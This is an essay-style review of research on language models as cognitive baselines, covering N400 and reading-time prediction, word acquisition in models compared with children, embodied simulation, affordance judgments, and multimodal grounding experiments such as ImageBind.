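Michaelov and Bergen state their finding in the title of a 2026 paper, *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*. One would expect better models to fit reading times better too, because people also read predictable words faster. In the 2021 comparison, the stronger transformers had already fit the N400 best.

Early results for reading time showed the same trend, but it then reversed. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, describe work by Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler in which the fit to reading time improved over the first 2 billion words of training and then declined. Larger models also tend to fit worse. This is partly because powerful models predict rare words too well, so their surprisal underestimates how long people spend on those words.

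Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. They argue that readers have little time to work out what the whole sentence means before the brain starts preparing the next eye movement. In ordinary reading, the eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds the first time they reach it, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the next movement. By their estimate, it begins preparing to leave a word no more than 450 milliseconds after the eyes landed on the previous one, when the N400 to that previous word may still be under way.

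They tested the idea on eye-tracking data from 470 people reading 55 short passages. Reading times correlated most strongly with the frequency of single words and word pairs, and progressively less with statistics based on longer sequences. In the Pythia models, the correlation between surprisal and reading time generally peaked at the point in training when the models' predictions most resembled these simple statistics. The evidence is correlational and comes from ordinary prose. Michaelov and Levy accept that distant words affect reading too, particularly in sentences psychologists design to be difficult.

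The split between the N400 and reading time complicates the use of a language model as a baseline. If an experimental condition still affects reading times after a researcher controls for surprisal from the strongest model available, readers might be using knowledge from outside language. They might instead be using cruder language statistics than the model does, in which case the effect could disappear once the researcher adds word frequency and word pairs to the regression. The strongest model is a sensible choice for estimating what a learner could get from text, but a poor one for estimating what a reader predicts in a quarter of a second. Researchers who want to control for "prediction" therefore have to specify which human response it is supposed to explain.

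### How models and children learn words

The N400 studies compare adults with fully trained models. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen instead tracked the order in which models learned words during training. They trained two recurrent networks and two transformers from scratch. One model of each type predicted words from the preceding text alone, and the other also used the text that followed.

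They tracked 611 words from the MacArthur-Bates inventory, a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. For each word, they took up to 512 occurrences in text held back from training, measured the average surprisal at about 200 points during training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. A word counted as learned when its curve reached the halfway point between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model achieved for that word. In one recurrent network, these values for the word "for" were 14.9 and 4.4 bits, so the cutoff was 9.65. For children, a word counted as learned at the age when half of them said it, according to parents' reports in the Wordbank database.

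Chang and Bergen then tested five properties that earlier research had linked to the age at which children learn a word.

| Property | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Frequent words earlier | Frequent words earlier |
| Sentence length | Words in longer sentences later (three of four models) | Words in longer sentences later |
| Word length | Longer words earlier | Shorter words earlier |
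| Concreteness | No significant effect | Concrete words earlier |
| Word class | Nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives (only in models using preceding text alone) | Nouns earlier than verbs and adjectives, function words last |

Sentence length is the best candidate for something that children and models have in common. A word in a long sentence has more surrounding material to sort through, and this slowed the models even though they had no other source of information. Part of the effect in children may therefore come from distributional learning. Sentence length is only a rough description of a word's surroundings, however. Unger, Chang, Bergen and colleagues (2024) take up the broader question of which surrounding words help children in *When is a Word in Good Company for Learning?*

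Frequency affected models and children in the same direction, but by itself it explained at least 91 percent of the variation in when models learned words and only 1 percent in when children did. The figure for children understates the importance of frequency, because children say function words such as "if" late even though these words are very common. When the regression included the other properties, frequency was a highly significant predictor for children too. But all five properties together still explained only 43 percent of the variation in children, compared with at least 92 percent in every model.

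Much of this difference may come from the training task. A model gets far more practice at predicting common words than rare ones. All four models first predicted words by their overall frequency, then by the neighbouring words, and only later used more of the context. At the frequency stage, predictions for a rare word such as "lollipop" could become worse than random guessing. Children don't have to predict every word. The first words they say include "hi", "woof" and "mommy", which can be used on their own, while the models started with words like "the" and "and".

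The task may also explain the effect of word length. The models handled each of these words as a single token, so they had no information about its length. Chang and Bergen suggest that shorter words tend to have more meanings, which makes them harder to predict. Children may have the same difficulty, but short words are also easier to pick out and pronounce.

The clearest sign that children use something besides language is that they learn concrete words early. The models showed no such effect, though they should have if children learned words like "ball" early only because concrete words occur in helpful contexts. Chang and Bergen take this as evidence for the importance of sensory experience and of children's developing concepts. They interpret children's early learning of nouns similarly, since many nouns name things a child can see and touch, but they list other possibilities. Children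 might have an inborn bias towards learning names for objects, or they might notice nouns more because English often puts them at the end of a sentence. Some studies have found that children learning Korean or Mandarin acquire verbs before nouns, though the evidence is disputed.

The argument about concreteness is weaker because the models and children learned from different kinds of language. The models trained on books and Wikipedia, where sentences averaged 15 tokens, while sentences in the sample of speech to children averaged 4.5. Adults may use concrete words in especially helpful ways when they talk to children, and Wikipedia would not contain those uses. "Kitty", "quack" and "yum" were among the last words the models learned. The models also trained on far more language, 852 million tokens compared with about 19 million words for a child in the first four years, so Chang and Bergen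 do not claim that a child given only language would learn words in the same order.

The order in which models learn words also depends on how researchers decide that a model has learned a word. Chang and Bergen raised and lowered their cutoff in steps of 10 percent and found that almost every effect kept its direction. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) compares more varied measures, and the order changes considerably between them. In a single model, "rock" and "knife" are among the first ten words learned according to one measure and among the last ten according to another. Parents' checklists record when a child says a word, and a fall in a model's surprisal is at best an indirect counterpart.

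## Embodied simulation and the limits of text

Sensory experience may help children learn concrete words early. It is also central to Bergen's older theory, proposed in *Louder Than Words*, that people understand sentences by embodied simulation. In this theory, words reactivate the brain systems that people use to perceive and act.

In his summary of the book, Bergen notes that listeners fill in details the speaker never mentioned, such as the curliness of a labradoodle's coat. He attributes this to brain networks that evolved for perception and action and are now also used for language. In *Embodied Simulation as a Theory of Language*, a review of the book, Davis gives the example that reading "John turned the key in the ignition" activates the part of the brain that controls the hand.

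The theory also offers an answer to the symbol grounding problem, which is how words can be about the world if only other words define them. Trott notes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that a language model trained only on text is close to a textbook case of this problem.

### Nails and beer bottles

Much of the behavioural evidence comes from a task that Stanfield and Zwaan used in 2001. A participant reads "He hammered the nail into the wall", then sees a picture of a nail and has to say whether the sentence mentioned that object. The nail is horizontal in some trials, as it would be in a wall, and vertical in others, but the correct answer is yes in both cases. A second sentence, "He hammered the nail into the floor", reverses which picture matches, so a difference between the pictures themselves can't explain faster responses to the matching one. Neither sentence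 mentions orientation and the task doesn't require it, so if people do respond faster to the matching picture, they have worked out the nail's orientation unprompted.

Winter and Bergen used the same logic in 2012 to test distance. Participants read about a beer bottle "in your fridge" or "on the end of the counter" and saw a large or small picture of it. In a second experiment, participants read about a baby crying in the next crib or down the hall and heard a loud or quiet recording of the crying.

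In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) reanalysed almost 17,000 trials from experiments on shape, orientation, size and volume. People took about 47 milliseconds longer when the picture or sound did not match the sentence. The delay is small, but the theory predicts only that a delay will occur.

The delay doesn't show whether simulation helps people understand the sentence. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that simulation might be a by-product of understanding. A reader could first infer in some abstract form that the nail is horizontal, and that thought could then activate the visual system. Readers would respond faster to the matching picture either way. If Mahon and Caramazza are right, a learner might be able to pick up the inference itself from text.

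### A movement effect that did not replicate

The evidence that sentences activate matching movements has held up less well. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported the action-sentence compatibility effect. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence. For example, they answered "Art gave you the pen" faster when moving the hand towards the body.

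Richard Morey and a large group of colleagues, including Bergen, tried to reproduce one version of the effect in a preregistered study published in 2021. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero. Glenberg and Kaschak, who first reported the effect, also took part, so it is hard to blame the result on inexperience with the experiment.

This removes a well-known reason to think that understanding a sentence prepares the body to act it out. It doesn't affect the picture-matching results, which come from a different task. It doesn't contradict the brain imaging either, but it makes it harder to dismiss the idea that the activation is only a by-product, since an effect on movement would have shown that the activation was strong enough to change what people do.

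Bergen has kept working on simulation. In 2025 he and his coauthors reported that people reading in a second language encode the implied shapes of objects in memory. But UC San Diego's page for his lab states only that simulation "might be" part of how people interpret language.

### Drying feet with a shirt

If bodily experience supplies something that text lacks, affordances are a sensible place to look for it. They depend on the agent's body as well as on the object, so a chair affords sitting for a person but not for an elephant. Few people have tried to chisel ice off a windscreen with a golf club or a ham sandwich, but anyone who has handled both knows that the golf club would work better. Writers seldom state such things because they are so obvious.

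In 2000 Glenberg and David Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios to test this. In one, Erik wades barefoot in a lake and then dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. They chose the objects using latent semantic analysis, an early distributional method that scores how closely words and passages are related. The shirt and the glasses scored as equally unrelated to the rest of the story. People found the shirt much more sensible than the glasses, and Glenberg and Robertson concluded that distributional information was not enough to explain how people understand language.

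*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which Bergen coauthored, repeated the experiment with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. Only GPT-3 distinguished the two objects, assigning "glasses" a higher surprisal than "shirt" (χ² = 9.1). This was the original GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, so instruction tuning can't explain the result. The result undermines the general conclusion from 2000, because a model had learned some of the distinction from text alone.

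The researchers then had 123 students rate the stories from 1 ("virtual nonsense") to 7 ("completely sensible") and applied the distributional baseline analysis. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13 percent of the variance in the ratings, while the condition (whether the object could do the job) explained 34 percent, so Jones and colleagues say that GPT-3 accounts for about a third of the effect. But those percentages measure each predictor separately. Adding surprisal to the regression reduced the χ² for the condition by only about a fifth, from 45.7 to 36.8, so by that measure GPT-3 accounted for even less of the human effect.

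GPT-3 may have fallen short because it has no body. The authors say that their results fit this explanation but fit others equally well. GPT-3 might have lacked innate concepts, a capacity for deliberate reasoning, or a workspace for holding intermediate steps. The authors do mention one piece of evidence suggesting that perception matters. In 2012 Brendan Johns and Michael Jones added people's ratings of the perceptual properties of words to a distributional model. Its similarity scores for these same stories then followed the human order, with the towel first, the shirt second and the glasses last.

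The measure may also be part of the problem. Drying your feet with a shirt is sensible but unusual, and a word's probability depends on how likely a writer is to mention something as well as on whether it would work. Michaelov and colleagues' example of the brake that issues a parking ticket shows how much the two can differ. GPT-3 might have learned more about shirts than we can tell from the probability of one word. It also dates from 2020, and Jones and colleagues expected more powerful models to narrow the gap.

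### Adding pictures to the training

A text-only model's failure doesn't show what is missing. Researchers can investigate by training a similar model on text plus one other source of information, such as pictures. If that model succeeds, the pictures probably supplied something the first model had not learned from text. If it still does worse than people, pictures of that kind are not enough either.

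In their 2024 study, Jones and colleagues applied this reasoning to the picture-matching experiments. Their main model, ImageBind, processes text, images, sound and other kinds of input. Its training gives a picture and its caption similar internal representations and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The researchers measured how similar the model's representation of "He hammered the nail into the wall" was to its representation of each picture. They then tested the two halves of the task separately, using plain descriptions such as "The nail was horizontal".

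| Implied feature | Sentence matches picture or sound | Sentence matches plain description | Plain description matches picture or sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orientation | No | No | Yes |
| Size | No | No | No |
| Volume | No | No | No |

The orientation row is the most informative. ImageBind could match a horizontal nail to the words "The nail was horizontal", so its difficulty was in inferring "horizontal" from "into the wall". With size and volume it failed at both the matching and the inference, perhaps because captions rarely depend on how far away the viewer is. The shape effect was the most reliable, and it also appeared in all three related image-and-text models the researchers tried, whereas the colour effect appeared in only one.

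For comparison, they gave the sentences and plain descriptions to GPT-2, a text-only model of similar size. Neither GPT-2 nor BERT showed sensitivity to any of the five features. The researchers take this as support for the idea that learning from pictures helps, but the comparison is weak. The difference between ImageBind and GPT-2 was not statistically significant. BERT had also failed the affordance test that GPT-3 passed, so a larger text-only model might have done better here. And GPT-2's training does little to encourage combining the meaning of a whole sentence into one representation, while ImageBind's training rewards it.

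The researchers also tested whether either model could explain people's reaction times. The χ² for matching was 63.9 before they controlled for any model, 64.0 after they controlled for GPT-2, and 38.4 after they controlled for ImageBind. ImageBind, which was trained on pictures, therefore accounted for some of the human effect, though most of it remained. The text-only GPT-2 accounted for none, but it had only written descriptions of the pictures and sounds that ImageBind processed directly.

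How a model combines words and pictures may matter as much as whether it has both. ViLT, which processes them together in one network, predicted reaction times in the shape experiment better than a version of CLIP, which processes them separately until the end. ViLT did better even though it had trained on about 4 million pairs of images and text, compared with CLIP's 400 million. But BridgeTower, which also lets words and pictures influence each other, did worse than CLIP, so the results give only mixed support to the view that human concepts are tightly bound up with perception.

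These findings complicate the case for simulation. Psychologists have treated the match effect as a sign that people simulate, yet ImageBind shows it for shape and colour after learning to pair images with text. Jones and colleagues suggest that either simulation is unnecessary for the effect or such models are themselves a working account of simulation. The first reading seems to fit ImageBind better, because the model processes sentences in a separate text network without running its visual network. ViLT is a better candidate for the second.

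### Learning from text and understanding it

Bergen's two lines of work can be read as addressing different questions. One holds that people understand language with the help of their bodies, and the other keeps finding how much a system without a body can learn. In *Embodiment, simulation and meaning* (2015), Bergen wrote that approaches to meaning differ in the questions they aim to answer, and he placed simulation among those concerned with how meaning works in real time in the people using language. The baseline studies are about what a learner could acquire from text. A person might learn from conversation that a shirt will dry wet feet, and still picture the shirt when reading about Erik. Bergen wrote the chapter before the language model papers, so extending his distinction to them is an interpretation.

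Learning other abilities also seems to require different things from using them. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) describes evidence that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty reasoning about other minds, while adults who lose language after a stroke show no pronounced difficulty. Language may therefore help people learn to reason about other minds without being necessary for doing so later. The reverse could be true of simulation, which people might use to understand things they could have learned without it.

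The two commitments still constrain each other. If a text-only model predicted the affordance ratings so well that the condition explained nothing more, that would weaken the claim that people need bodily experience to acquire this knowledge. It would also remove one reason to believe in simulation, because language statistics alone could explain the ratings. People might still simulate, but the evidence would have to come from elsewhere. Similarly, surprisal already accounts for several N400 effects without appeal to simulation.

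A residual effect is not direct evidence for simulation either, because it could have one of the other explanations listed in the affordance study. Jones and colleagues suggest experiments on people instead, which could limit participants' physical experience with an object or keep their non-linguistic systems busy while they read. If people then became worse at telling sensible uses from silly ones, their judgments would depend partly on the body.

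### The experience already in the text

A language model has no body, but it learns from text written by people who do. The blog post *ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding* calls ChatGPT "parasitic" on the meanings in those people's heads, which they acquired through their senses and actions. On this view, GPT-3's partial success with the shirt shows only that it could draw on text by people who had worn shirts and dried themselves.

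The objection seems right about where the information came from. It rules out the conclusion that bodies are irrelevant to meaning, since no one has trained a model on the language of a community without bodies. But it doesn't undermine the argument about learning, because children also hear language from people with bodies, and the baseline studies are meant to estimate how much those people can pass on by talking. If anything, the objection makes failures more interesting, since GPT-3 fell well short of the human ratings even after training on billions of words from people who had handled shirts and glasses.

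Researchers disagree about how much of that experience gets into language. Lupyan and colleagues think a great deal does. They describe a vocabulary as a store of ready-made abstractions that no individual could have invented alone. People who lack number words, for example, struggle to represent exact quantities even in a society that uses numbers. They argue that a powerful enough system that learns to predict text will also learn, "through human eyes", much about the world that produced the text, including how things look and what causes what.

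This argument works best for distinctions that people have found worth naming. Nobody has a word for clothes that could be used as a towel, and Glenberg and Robertson chose their examples because readers were unlikely to have met them before. Lupyan and colleagues themselves say that for the kinds of intelligence people share with other animals, non-linguistic input should be enough and usually more effective than language. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, also warn researchers not to assume that language models represent all of word meaning.

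In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) starts from those shared abilities, noting that mice learn to move about and handle objects without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. He infers that brains come equipped to build models of the physical world, and that language later extends this ability. His evidence includes a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which models trained on images and text could name the colours of stacked blocks but struggled to match people's judgments of whether the stack would fall.

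Those models had pictures, so a missing modality can't be the whole explanation, at least for the systems of that time. Tenenbaum thinks they lacked a way to simulate what would happen next in a scene. An earlier program by Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick did this with an approximate physics engine, like those used in video games, and closely matched people's judgments. Jones and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2022 that language models might lack a capacity to simulate new events.

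Tenenbaum and his colleagues later replaced the pictures with written descriptions, such as "a tall stack of red blocks". A language model translated each description into a program, and the physics engine simulated what would happen if someone bumped the table. The results predicted people's judgments almost as well as the picture version had. Tenenbaum acknowledges that people wrote at least part of the modelling code, so the experiment doesn't show how anyone acquires knowledge of how objects behave. It also doesn't show that this knowledge has to be embodied, because the program simulates falling blocks without anything like the human systems for sight and movement that Bergen's theory depends on.
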